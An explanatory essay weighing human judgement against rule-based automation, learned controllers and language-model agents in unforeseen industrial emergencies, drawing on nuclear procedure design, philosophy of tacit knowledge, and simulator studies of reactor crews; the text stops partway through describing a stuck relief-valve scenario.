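# Human judgement and rule-based automation in industrial emergencies that no procedure foresaw

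## How industrial plants are controlled, and the argument about novel emergencies

Power stations, electricity grids and chemical works combine automatic control, written procedures and human supervision. Automatic equipment keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their intended values and shuts plant down when they stray too far. Operators in a control room watch the process, adjust it and, when something breaks, follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Occasionally a *novel emergency* occurs, in which neither the designers nor the procedure writers foresaw the cause, the combination of faults or the course of events.

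A long-standing view in engineering and safety research is that only human judgement can deal with novel emergencies, because automation and procedures contain only what somebody thought of beforehand. On this view, AI will fail in these emergencies too. The view combines several claims about plants, rules, machines and people, which need different evidence.

### What happens when a pump fails

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of nuclear power reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. These are large heat exchangers in which a separate supply of water boils into steam that drives the turbine. Feedwater pumps replace the water that boils away. Suppose one of these pumps stops.

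*Regulatory control*, the set of feedback loops that hold the process steady from minute to minute, responds first. A controller compares the measured water level with the intended level and opens a valve in proportion to the difference, then opens it further if the difference persists. If the remaining pumps have spare capacity, the level recovers and the crew may only need to log the fault. The loop contains no information about why the level fell, but it works for any cause as long as opening the valve brings in more water.

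If the level keeps falling past a set value, an *alarm* sounds. The alarm alerts the operators but does not change anything in the plant. Because a single failure disturbs many measurements, operators may get dozens of alarms within a minute.

The *protection system* acts at a still lower limit. This independent automatic equipment shuts down or isolates plant when a measured value crosses a set limit. It usually has several sensors for the same quantity and acts when enough of them agree. Here it drops the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction, and starts auxiliary pumps. Chemical works have equivalents that close feed valves, and grids have relays that disconnect a faulty line or cut off customers when the frequency drops. All of this is *rule-based automation*, meaning control or protection whose designers fixed both the conditions and the responses in advance.

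After shutdown, radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, roughly six or seven per cent of full power at first and about one per cent some hours later. The crew opens its *emergency operating procedures*, the written step-by-step instructions that it must follow after an emergency shutdown, and checks that the rods are in and that the auxiliary pumps are delivering water. If the pumps are not, the procedures lead through a series of alternatives, ending with "feed and bleed". Operators then pump fresh water straight into the reactor circuit and let hot water and steam out through relief valves, which cools the core without the steam generators. The 2019 guide to accident management from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives feed and bleed as an example of a preventive strategy.

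A plant's *design basis* is the set of accidents for which engineers sized its safety equipment. The IAEA's *Development and Review of Plant Specific Emergency Operating Procedures* (2006) treats emergency procedures as essential for preventing core damage both within the design basis and beyond it. So an accident beyond the design basis is not necessarily a novel emergency, because someone may have foreseen it, judged it too rare to build for, and still written instructions.

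If cooling fails altogether and the fuel starts to break down, the crew moves from emergency procedures to *severe accident management guidelines*. The IAEA recommends that emergency procedures be prescriptive, but that guidelines for a damaged core prescribe only actions whose benefit nobody doubts, such as lowering the pressure in the reactor circuit. Otherwise, the guidelines should offer a range of actions, describe the good and bad consequences of each, and leave room for alternatives, because it is uncertain what state the plant is in, which systems still work, and when and how any action will take effect. Control-room staff authorise actions under the emergency procedures, whereas under the guidelines the on-site emergency director decides, based on written recommendations from a technical support centre. The NEA, the nuclear agency of the OECD, counts the need for stronger provisions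 for such accidents among the key lessons of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

Nuclear guidance already incorporates part of the argument about judgement, because it prescribes less as less can be known about the plant. Crews still don't have to improvise from nothing, since engineers prepare a list of possible actions beforehand, with the case for and against each, and staff drill with it.

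### Procedures based on events and on symptoms

Before 1979, emergency procedures were typically *event-based*. The crew first diagnosed what had happened, such as a burst pipe or a lost pump, then followed the procedure for it. If they misdiagnosed the event, they followed the wrong procedure, and for some events there was no procedure to follow. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to change this. One aim of the NRC's *Task HF4* was to let operators control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event".

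Under *symptom-based* procedures, the crew watches a few safety functions, such as keeping the core cool, and restores whichever one is failing. In the pump example, a low water level combined with too little flow triggers the procedure, and the first steps are the same whether a motor burned out or somebody shut the wrong valve. EDF Energy, the British nuclear operator, describes a related "State Oriented Approach", in which the state of the plant guides the emergency procedures.

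*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report from the years after Three Mile Island, concluded that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidelines, but raised a concern about different accidents that share symptoms. For example, pressure in the reactor circuit may fall because the circuit is leaking or because a broken steam pipe is cooling it, and the best response differs. Crews following these procedures still have to judge whether the entry conditions hold, which of several paths to follow, and whether the last action worked.

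Even so, the change matters for the argument about rules. A symptom-based procedure need not fail when a fault occurs that nobody foresaw, although anyone who thinks of a procedure as a list of faults and remedies would expect it to.

### Degrees of novelty

How much trouble an unforeseen event makes for rules depends on what exactly nobody foresaw.

Sometimes every fault is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, the feedwater pump might fail while one steam generator has a leaking tube. The response to lost feedwater is to get water into a steam generator, and the response to a leaking tube is to isolate that steam generator. If the only working supply leads to the leaking one, two sound instructions conflict and somebody has to weigh them. Procedure writers can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the safety functions, and the IAEA recommends that they consider combinations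 of events, further equipment failures and human errors. But the number of combinations grows quickly, with fifty possible faults making 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

The fault itself may also be one that nobody foresaw. For example, a software defect could stop the drives of all the feedwater pumps in the same second. No event-based procedure would cover it, but operators could still use a symptom-based procedure if the fault produced a symptom the writers foresaw and the listed remedies still worked.

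Any rule fares worse when its own premise is false. Many level gauges infer the height of the water from the pressure difference between the vessel and a reference tube full of water. If heat boils the reference tube dry, the gauge reads high while the vessel empties. An instruction to cut the flow once the level has recovered then does harm even if followed perfectly, and adding rules that rely on the same gauge does not help. To address some of this, the IAEA recommends arrangements for making decisions when instruments are lost or incorrect, including estimates from steam tables and precalculated graphs. It also suggests drills that deliberately give staff inaccurate information. However, the human crew reads the same gauges as the automation, and whether it notices that one of them is wrong is an empirical question.

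### Rules, trained controllers and language models

Different kinds of automation would respond to these events differently. Rule-based automation does what its designers specified. It does nothing new if no condition matches, and it acts wrongly if a condition matches for the wrong reason. The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) describes rules as a powerful and concise way to express knowledge, but warns that the decision trees behind them can grow enormously and become hard to maintain.

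A *learned controller* is a control program trained on data or simulation instead of built from written rules. The same specialists listed learning by example as one of the traits that distinguish neural networks from traditional computing. Plants in the 1990s used these networks mainly to condition signals and detect errors. A learned controller computes some action for any set of readings, so it doesn't have the gaps that a list of rules can have. Its weakness is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it is used in. Within the range of its training, it may handle combinations of readings that nobody wrote a rule for. Outside that range, its action may be good or absurd, and the output may not show which.

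A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text, reads plant information and proposes or carries out actions. The text may include physics, equipment manuals and accounts of past accidents, so the agent can propose a step that no procedure for the plant contains. It can also propose a plausible step that is wrong, so designers may add an *action validator*, a separate check that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it reaches the plant. If the validator runs on fixed rules, those rules still cannot anticipate every emergency, but the problem is milder because they only have to exclude dangerous actions, not find the good one.

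The claim that automation cannot go beyond its rules is true almost by definition for rule-based automation. For learned controllers and language-model agents, it is a prediction that tests can support or refute.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Some industrial emergencies will be novel, however carefully designers and procedure writers work.
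2. In a novel emergency, rule-based automation and written procedures may supply no action, or the wrong one.
3. Learned controllers and language-model agents will fail there too, because their training does not cover such events.
4. Experienced people can work out a good response, because they understand the plant in ways that go beyond the written rules. Part of this is *tacit knowledge*: knowledge that a person uses in acting but has not stated, and perhaps cannot fully state, as rules.
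5. The people on duty will be in a position to use that ability: present, informed, practised, and with enough time and authority.

Therefore plants must keep people in charge of novel emergencies and must not leave such decisions to automation alone.

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, make a current version of this case in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which examines AI in critical infrastructure, especially in robots and other physical equipment. They expect surprises to persist even as technology improves. People understand some risks only in part, know about others without recognising them as risks, and cannot imagine others at all. In tightly coupled systems, a small disruption can spread until the whole system goes down. Where no adequate rules exist, they argue, AI systems may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or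 behave erratically. Humans keep an advantage in interpreting context, making value judgements and reframing the problem.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also conflates premises 2 and 3. Sharma and Pursiainen attribute failure sometimes to missing rules and sometimes to conditions outside the training data, which are different defects and may need different fixes. They do not discuss language-model agents separately.

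Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human decisions in a crisis. People make more misjudgements, their attention becomes more selective, and they tolerate less complexity. The stream of alerts from AI support can make the overload worse. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient on its own, and they propose "bounded autonomy" under four modes of human oversight. They accept full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing load on a grid within milliseconds. Their argument is against full autonomy, but it does not support leaving a crew to work unaided.

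Accident reports are the main evidence for premise 1, but they need careful reading, because an engineer may have described the event in a memo years before it astonished the crew. They also bear on premise 2, where a fixed rule did damage, and they provide evidence for and against premise 4, since some operators saved a plant by improvising and others wrecked one. Theories of rules and tacit knowledge can explain why premises 2 and 4 might hold, but not how often they do. Simulator studies, in which researchers give a real crew a fault that its procedures do not fit, are a better source for that. Studies of people who override a formula's recommendation also test premise 4, since they count how often the override improves the result.

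General statements about crises support less of the argument than they seem to. *When Systems Fail*, an article on protecting infrastructure, argues that checklists and chains of command provide order only up to a point. It cites the sabotage that blacked out part of Berlin in January 2026, when rigid plans alone could not restore power to tens of thousands of people in freezing weather. This supports premise 2, but it would support premise 4 only if improvisation restored power sooner.

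Premise 3 depends on trials of the systems themselves on simulated grids and plant faults, and an old result may not describe current systems. Some researchers expect the premise to prove at least partly false. For example, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025) says AI has high potential to make safety-critical networks more flexible and more resilient to natural and human-made hazards.

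Premise 5 gets the least attention in most versions of the argument, although the worry behind it is old. In 1998 the IAEA specialists described how an automated plant might run well with hardly any operator involvement until something went wrong, and then require important decisions from "a stressed and ill informed operator". Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* makes a similar point about current systems, in which people intervene less often but the decisions left to them are likely to be more complex and more urgent. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people watch automation for a period and then take over from it. These experiments measure the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation instead of controlling the process themselves.

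The conclusion also depends on how AI systems compare with human crews, which none of the premises addresses. An AI system that mishandles many novel emergencies could still be the better choice if crews mishandle more of them. A crew with AI support might do better than either alone, or worse if the alerts overwhelm it. Settling this requires trials that test people and machines on the same faults, because separate failure rates from different events can't show which does better.

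## Why rules run out, and what tacit knowledge could add

Two theoretical arguments support the premise that rules and procedures will sometimes prescribe no action, or the wrong one. The first is that a plant can go wrong in more ways than anybody could list. The second is that a rule does not determine how to apply it, so even with a complete list, someone would have to judge which entry fits. Theories of expertise try to explain what experienced people have that a list lacks.

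### Counting the combinations

Suppose part of a plant has twenty components, each of which either works or has failed. Two can fail together in 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 ways, and three in 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 ways. Because each component has two possible states, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations in all, and everything works in only one of them. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each combination that includes a failure would need about a hundred working years.

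Even this count leaves out partial failures, such as a valve sticking half open, and the order of failures, which for three components can be any of six. Most combinations, however, are very unlikely. If each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, independently of the rest, exactly two fail in about one month in 5,000 and exactly three in about one in 900,000. Designers can reasonably ignore such cases as long as the failures are independent. But if one flood can reach the pumps, the switchgear and the standby generators, all three failing together is about as likely as the flood.

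Nobody can write a complete list of causes, but rules might still cover them all, because a rule need not mention a cause.

### Requisite variety and the reply from feedback

In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), turned the worry about numbers into a theorem. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator that tries to hold some essential quantity steady against disturbances. The online article *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If the regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the essential quantity ends up with two different values. Perfect regulation therefore takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In symbols:

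V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

"Variety" here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. K is the variety that the system absorbs passively, as a large reserve of water absorbs a short interruption in supply. Suppose there are 2^20 disturbances (20 bits) and 1,024 responses (10 bits), and K is zero. Then the outcomes have at least 10 bits of variety, which means at least 1,024 different outcomes where the designer wanted one.

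One response often produces the same outcome for different disturbances, so a short list of rules may cover many combinations of failures. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving about at random more or moving less, and can normally find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment. The law seems to rule out short lists of rules if every combination of failures counts as a separate disturbance, but its derivation assumes that one response to two disturbances always gives two outcomes.

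The level controller in the pump example similarly uses one response for many causes. A controller can also produce many different responses by repeating a few simple actions. If it chooses between "more" and "less" twenty times in a row, it can produce any of 2^20 sequences, and the measurements guide it towards one that suits the fault. However, it needs enough time to make those choices before the damage is done.

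Symptom-based procedures reduce the number of cases in the same way. If a procedure tracks five safety functions, each either satisfied or failing, the crew has to tell apart 32 conditions instead of a million. This is a strong reply to the argument from numbers, and anyone who claims that rules cannot handle unforeseen causes has to answer it.

### Where feedback rules fail

The automated response depends on an accurate measurement, a working way to act on it, and that action having to serve only one purpose.

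A *false sensor* breaks the first condition. Suppose a gauge reads half a metre too high. A controller that adjusts the valve until the reading matches the target will leave the true level half a metre too low. A more precise controller would not correct this, because the error is in the gauge. If instead the gauge sticks slightly above the target, the controller keeps closing the valve until no water comes in. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* includes the general principle that the information available to a regulator limits how much appropriate selection it can perform.

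Engineers can also write rules to catch a misleading gauge. If more water flows into a vessel than leaves it as steam, the level should rise, so a program can flag a gauge that shows it falling. But this check relies on two flow meters, and the event that affected the gauge may also have affected them.

With a *missing actuator*, the measurement is right but the equipment needed to act on it is unavailable. Opening the feed valve, for example, does nothing if no pump is running. Procedure writers can list substitutes, as in the series of alternatives that ends with feed and bleed. Once an event has disabled everything on the list, someone has to find equipment not intended for the job, such as a fire pump and a hose.

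*Conflicting goals* make a feedback rule fail even when all the equipment works. Opening the vent on an overheating chemical vessel lowers the pressure but releases toxic gas, so one valve cannot satisfy both a rule that limits pressure and a rule that forbids release. A designer can give the pressure limit priority in advance, because a burst vessel would release everything. That ranking might be wrong when the pressure is only just over its limit and the wind is blowing towards a school.

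### Rules for applying rules

The argument about application comes from a philosophy paper, Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), which attacked the view that acting intelligently means first consulting the right propositions and then carrying them out. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, since he would have to apply that one too. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of consulting a rule, nobody could ever begin.

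In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) shows the same regress with an instruction manual. The reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that knowledge required further instructions, those would require more instructions, without end. Emergency procedures have the same gap. An instruction to move on "if feedwater flow is adequate" does not define "adequate". If the writer adds a number, the crew must still judge whether to believe the flow meter, and if the writer adds a comparison with a second meter, the two may disagree.

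Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) observed in *Philosophical Investigations* that a sign-post does not show whether to follow its finger or go the opposite way. With enough ingenuity, someone can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it, and each new interpretation needs interpreting in turn. His answer was that following a rule is a practice. People learn by training and custom to react to the sign in a particular way, and usually no doubt arises. The sign-post is in order if it serves its purpose "under normal circumstances". He was not writing about power stations, but in a novel emergency the circumstances that everybody took for granted no longer hold.

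Philosophers still dispute how much the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Carl Ginet's reply that people act on what they know without first thinking about it, as when someone leaving a room turns the door knob automatically. Jason Stanley, who holds that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, likewise argues that automatic mechanisms end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this does not adequately explain skilled action.

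Whoever is right about people, a mechanism clearly ends the regress in a machine. The wiring of a protection relay fixes what it does at each voltage, so no further rule is needed. The regress is therefore no reason to think that automation cannot follow rules, but it does show a weakness in automation. The wiring settles in advance how the rule applies in every case, including cases where the designer would have wanted something else. A person can ask what the rule is for and whether following it now serves that purpose.

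Wittgenstein also distinguished the machine in a drawing, whose parts can move only as drawn, from the actual machine, whose parts may bend, break or melt. A logic diagram of a protection system is a machine in the first sense, but many of the events that worry engineers happen to the actual machine.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

If applying a rule takes something other than a further rule, that something may be tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea how she does it, or the wrong idea.

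Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this with two kinds of awareness. A blind man with a stick attends to the kerb at its tip, and relies on the jerks against his palm without attending to them. If he concentrated on his palm, he would lose track of the kerb. Similarly, a medical student can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until the student has learned at the bedside to see the disease in the patient. Polanyi thought that instructions always leave a gap, which the learner has to bridge by his own intelligent effort.

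Polanyi supported this with experiments. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants soon anticipated a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded a shock. They had learned to tell the syllables apart without being able to say what they were responding to. An operator may be doing the same thing when she feels that something is wrong with the plant before she can say what it is. But the participants learned from repeated pairings of syllable and shock, so the experiment gives no reason to expect them to be right about a syllable they had never seen.

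The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term covered different things. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three kinds, and each has different consequences for automation:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. A shift supervisor may know that a certain valve sticks in cold weather and never have written it down. Automation lacks this only until someone asks the supervisor.
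- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle or feeling through a handwheel that a valve has seated. The difficulty lies in human powers of description, and engineers have built machines that balance bicycles.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. It includes knowing when colleagues would expect an operator to set an instruction aside, or what risk to a nearby town is acceptable.

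Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is the key to distinguishing the kinds of tacit knowledge. It shows that much of what goes unsaid could be said. A good part of what veteran operators know and the manuals omit is probably relational, in which case the remedy is better manuals. Collins thought collective knowledge was the real obstacle for machines, because nobody knew how to make a machine a member of a society. He published that in 2010, before language models were trained on much of what societies have written. Reading about a practice is still not the same as taking part in it, but we can be less sure of the gap between them than we could in 2010.

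### How experts recognise a situation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, built a theory of expertise on similar ideas. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages. A novice follows rules that ignore context, such as "change gear at this speed". An advanced beginner also notices features that no rule defines, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer picks a plan and decides which features matter for it. A proficient performer recognises the kind of situation at once but still works out what to do, while an expert usually sees what to do at once as well. The Dreyfuses concluded that programs built from experts' stated rules would not reach expert performance, because the experts had stopped using those rules.

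The psychologist Gary Klein reached a related view by interviewing fire commanders about real incidents in the 1980s. The commanders rarely compared options, and most said they had simply known what to do. Klein's *recognition-primed decision model* describes how that could work. In the case of the failed feedwater pump, it would go like this:

1. **Cues.** The operator notices that the level in a steam generator is falling, the feed flow is low and the pump motor draws no current.
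2. **Match.** These cues fit a familiar pattern, the loss of a pump. The pattern brings with it what to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. **Mental simulation.** The operator imagines the usual response in this particular plant. Starting the standby pump should turn the level round within a minute or so, unless the tank it draws from is nearly empty. If the response fails in imagination, the operator changes it or tries the next one.
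4. **Action.** The operator takes the first response that seems to work. If the plant then departs from what the pattern predicted, the operator goes back to the cues.

This explains how people act well in seconds, without weighing alternatives, in situations like those they have met before. Klein later agreed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that such intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have had the chance to learn its patterns.

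If expertise is the recognition of patterns, it should fail in a truly novel emergency for much the same reason that a list of rules does. Experts might do worse than fail to recognise the event, since a familiar-looking alarm can lead them to misidentify it with confidence. Defenders of human judgement therefore cannot rely on experts' speed and fluency with ordinary problems as evidence of how they will handle new kinds.

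Recognition may still help with novelty in two ways. Most novel emergencies have familiar parts, so an operator can recognise a failed pump and a leaking tube even if she has never seen them together. And people who know the normal pattern well can notice when events do not fit it. One of Klein's cases was a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. He noticed that his picture of the fire was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. He learned only later that the main fire was in the basement below. This is a single case told afterwards, and people are unlikely to recount the times when similar unease came to nothing.

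### Reasoning from an understanding of the plant

When people fail to recognise a situation, they have to reason their way through it. The standard account of this reasoning comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish atomic research laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had helped design a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronics. His 1983 paper, *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention. *Rule-based* behaviour applies a stored rule or procedure to a situation the person recognises. People need *knowledge-based* behaviour when no rule is available. They set an explicit goal, use a mental model of the system to predict what different plans would do, and choose one.

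An operator can read the same instrument at all three levels. An operator who continuously steers the needle of a flow meter back to its set point is working at the level of skill. One who recalibrates a meter because it shows flow through a shut valve, knowing that this probably means it needs recalibrating, is applying a rule. If the needle still shows flow after that, the operator has to think about what the water is doing, and may work out that there is a leak. Rasmussen stressed that switching to this way of reading an instrument is difficult. He quoted the operators of Three Mile Island, who were still looking for the right procedure although nobody had written one. They told Congress that they had interpreted a gauge using their emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents that the designers had foreseen.

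Rasmussen's account also shows how someone could invent a response. People can describe a plant at several levels, from the physical form of its parts, through what each component does and how water and energy flow, up to the purpose of the whole. Because different equipment can serve the same purpose, an operator can move up from "the feedwater pump has stopped" to "heat must leave the core", then back down to any equipment that could carry heat away. In this way, the operator can find substitutes that no procedure lists. This is the best theoretical reason for expecting people to cope with a missing actuator. Comparing what several instruments imply about the flow of water may also expose a false sensor reading. But understanding the plant, even completely, doesn't resolve conflicting goals, because a person may still have to decide which harm is worse.

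The same account gives reasons for doubt. People can keep only a few elements of a problem in mind at once, so they work through a complicated plant in a chain of simple steps. They seldom go back or develop an alternative, and they may slip into well-practised routines. Johnson's notes on Rasmussen's levels, in *Rasmussen*, list incomplete or incorrect knowledge, workload and external constraints as sources of error in this kind of reasoning. An emergency makes most of these worse. Better displays may help. *Ecological Interface Design*, by Vicente and Rasmussen, proposed interfaces that support all three levels without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires.

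The case for tacit knowledge is also in tension with itself, because knowledge-based reasoning draws on the part of expertise that is easiest to state, such as conservation of mass, how heat moves and what is connected to what. Engineers have written most of this down. If it is what saves a plant in a novel emergency, the decisive knowledge is not especially tacit, and a machine could in principle use it. A defender of tacit knowledge can cite Ryle's chess player and reply that an operator can know the physics without knowing which part of it matters now, or when to stop looking for a procedure. That reply is plausible, but it gives tacit knowledge only a supporting role in reasoning, much smaller than the usual argument suggests.

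### Learned systems and distribution shift

Ryle and the Dreyfuses argued that skill does not consist of stated rules. Their argument applies to automation built from stated rules, but it does not apply in the same way to a learned controller. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the controller's outputs score well, and often nobody can say what rule the result follows. In Polanyi's terms, such a system can discriminate without being able to tell how, like the people who anticipated shocks.

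The controller follows rules only in the sense that its computer executes each step of arithmetic exactly, and none of those rules is about pumps. Similarly, a person's nerve cells presumably obey the laws of physics, but that doesn't make the person a rule-follower in the sense that Ryle attacked. Hubert Dreyfus saw that his main argument against AI did not apply to neural networks, but he still doubted whether they would generalise from examples as people do.

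Premise 3, the claim that AI will fail in novel emergencies too, therefore needs its own support, and people usually support it by citing *distribution shift*. This means that the situations in which a system works follow a probability distribution, q, that differs from the distribution p of the situations in which it trained. Training makes the average error small under p. After a shift, the readings may be unfamiliar, as when a river is colder than in any training run, or familiar readings may call for a different action, as when a gauge has begun to read too high.

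Suppose the right action for any given readings has not changed, and no situation is more than B times as common in use as it was in training. Then the average error in use is at most B times the average error under training conditions. For a situation that never occurred in training, no finite B exists, so this guarantee disappears. The system may still handle that situation well, but its test scores don't guarantee that it will. Even within the training range, the average can obscure failures in rare situations. A controller that errs in one case in a thousand could be wrong every time in a condition that makes up one case in ten thousand, and this would barely affect the average.

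However, an event that no designer foresaw may lie well inside the range of training if a simulator produces faults at random, so novelty is not the same as distribution shift. A computer that simulated one combination per second would get through all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty components in about twelve days, which is a serious answer to the argument from numbers. With fifty components it would take some 36 million years, so the controller would have to generalise from a sample. The simulator also contains only the physics that somebody put into it, so training won't include a gauge that misreads when its reference tube boils dry unless somebody modelled one.

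Crews face distribution shift too, because they train on simulators built by much the same engineers and see far fewer combinations. The argument that people have the advantage therefore depends on the claim that they generalise better beyond their training than machines do, perhaps because they can reason from an understanding of the plant or notice when that understanding is wrong. How learned controllers perform outside their training is a matter for experiment. Language-model agents are harder still to compare with people, because their training text is so broad that it is hard to say which emergencies lie outside it. A fair test has to use faults that the agent cannot have read about.

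## Simulator studies of nuclear crews whose procedures did not fit

A full-scale training simulator copies a plant's control room and computes how the plant would respond, so researchers can give many crews the same fault and count how many deal with it. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, used two such simulators to see what crews do when their emergency procedures do not quite fit the situation. Views differ on whether operators need only follow the steps or must still work out for themselves what is wrong with the plant.

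Up to 11 crews at each of two pressurised-water reactors took part during their regular refresher training. Some were working shift crews, and others were made up of administrative staff keeping up their licences. Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies, making four scenarios and 38 usable cases in all. In a typical crew of four or five, the supervising operator read the procedure aloud and directed two operators at the controls. A shift supervisor approved important actions, and a technical adviser kept track of the safety functions.

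The researchers filmed the crews, transcribed the relevant dialogue and separated what the current procedure step called for from what it did not. Reading a gauge because the step required it counted as following the procedure, while reading it to test a suspicion counted as evidence of *situation assessment*, which means building an explanation of what the plant is doing. The researchers also looked for crews that weighed the consequences of an action, filled a gap in a procedure or skipped a step. They could count only what people said or did on camera, so an operator who noticed a symptom but kept quiet about it was recorded as not having noticed it.

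### A leak with no instructions for finding it

At the first plant, high-pressure reactor water leaked through valves into the residual heat removal system, low-pressure pipework that cools the core after shutdown. A relief valve in that system discharged into a tank inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The tank burst and set off radiation alarms. An ordinary leak inside the containment would have set off the same alarms, so the procedures led crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. Then a pipe in the overloaded system broke in the auxiliary building, outside the containment. The procedures included a step to identify and isolate the leak, but no instructions for doing so.

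Eight of the 11 crews settled on a single cause that explained the symptoms in both buildings. One knew only that something was wrong with the heat removal system, and two thought there were two unrelated leaks. Much depended on whether a crew noticed the alarm for high pressure in that system, which sounded among many others just before the reactor shut down. The five crews that noticed it all checked the system's gauges, although no step in the procedures required this, and four of them located the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, telephoned with a strong hint. Luck played some part, because the alarm sounded as much as 30 seconds before the shutdown in some runs and less than ten seconds before it in others.

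One crew worked out the answer without the alarm or the hint. About half an hour after the shutdown, its supervising operator called the crew together. He said it bothered him that the first sign of trouble had come from the tank that later burst. Whatever was leaking had to be going into that tank, so the crew used the plant drawings to check the pipes that fed it. They suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps, asked what closing the line from the seals would do, and closed it. The pressure kept falling.

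The supervising operator then asked which alarm had come in first. The printed log showed that it was the alarm for high pressure in the heat removal system. A colleague inferred that reactor water was flowing backwards through check valves, which should let water through in only one direction, and the crew considered shutting a valve on that line. Someone objected that this would disable an emergency cooling system during a leak. Another operator answered that the reactor pressure was still too high for that system's pump to deliver any water, so they would lose nothing for the moment.

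This is an example of Rasmussen's knowledge-based reasoning, and little of the knowledge behind it was tacit. The crew used drawings, an alarm log and some simple facts about pumps, all of which were or could have been written down. But they had to decide for themselves to look at the log, and another crew with the same clues never found the problem.

Some crews that understood the leak were still wary of acting on their own judgement. Ten of the 11 considered shutting the valve in question. Six decided to shut it immediately and four held back, three of them because no procedure called for it.

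### A procedure that crews could not reach

The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak. The instructions for an ordinary leak sent crews to it if they found radiation in the auxiliary building at a certain step. Roth and colleagues timed the fault so that the radiation would appear after that step. They also suppressed the pressure alarm and made a heat exchanger break instead of a pipe, which let radioactive water into a separate cooling circuit. Of the nine crews, six passed the step before the radiation appeared, two had already moved to a different procedure, and only one met the written condition. The rules for using the procedures gave the other eight no reason to go back.

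All nine crews eventually saw that something was wrong with the heat removal system. Five became suspicious because pressure and humidity inside the containment were lower than they expected with the reactor circuit losing water that fast. They noticed this because they knew what an ordinary leak would do.

The broken heat exchanger was harder to find. Five crews traced the second leak to it, one after an instructor gave them the answer. At least seven crews isolated the heat exchanger anyway, some prompted by a separate procedure for faults in that cooling circuit.

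The crew that struggled most had trouble sharing what it knew. Its shift supervisor saw the tank burst but did not tell the supervising operator. The crew discovered the heat removal problem late and by accident, when a gauge behaved oddly during an unrelated step. The supervising operator then assumed that equipment reported as "out of service" was already isolated. Nobody corrected him, and the leaking heat exchanger stayed connected.

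One crew at this plant got caught in a loop between two procedures. With the injection pumps running, pressure in the reactor circuit rose slightly, which led the crew to the procedure for stopping the pumps. With all but one pump off, the pressure fell, and the crew had to return to the beginning. The pumps only just kept up with the leak, so the loop could have continued indefinitely, but the crew needed to move on to cooling the plant down.

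On the second round, the technical adviser saw what was happening and suggested leaving the pump off, so that the pressure would be falling when the crew next reached the step that had diverted them. An expert on the procedures later preferred a different solution, but it also departed from the literal wording. Each instruction was sensible by itself, and someone had to think about what the procedures were meant to achieve to see that following them all would not resolve the situation.

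### A relief valve that read closed

The other emergency was a total loss of feedwater, for which the procedures can end with feed and bleed. While trying to restore the supply, crews had to open and then close a relief valve on the pressuriser, the vessel whose cushion of steam keeps the reactor circuit under pressure. The researchers made this valve leak while its indicator showed it as closed. The procedures dealt mainly with the feedwater and were no help with the leak.

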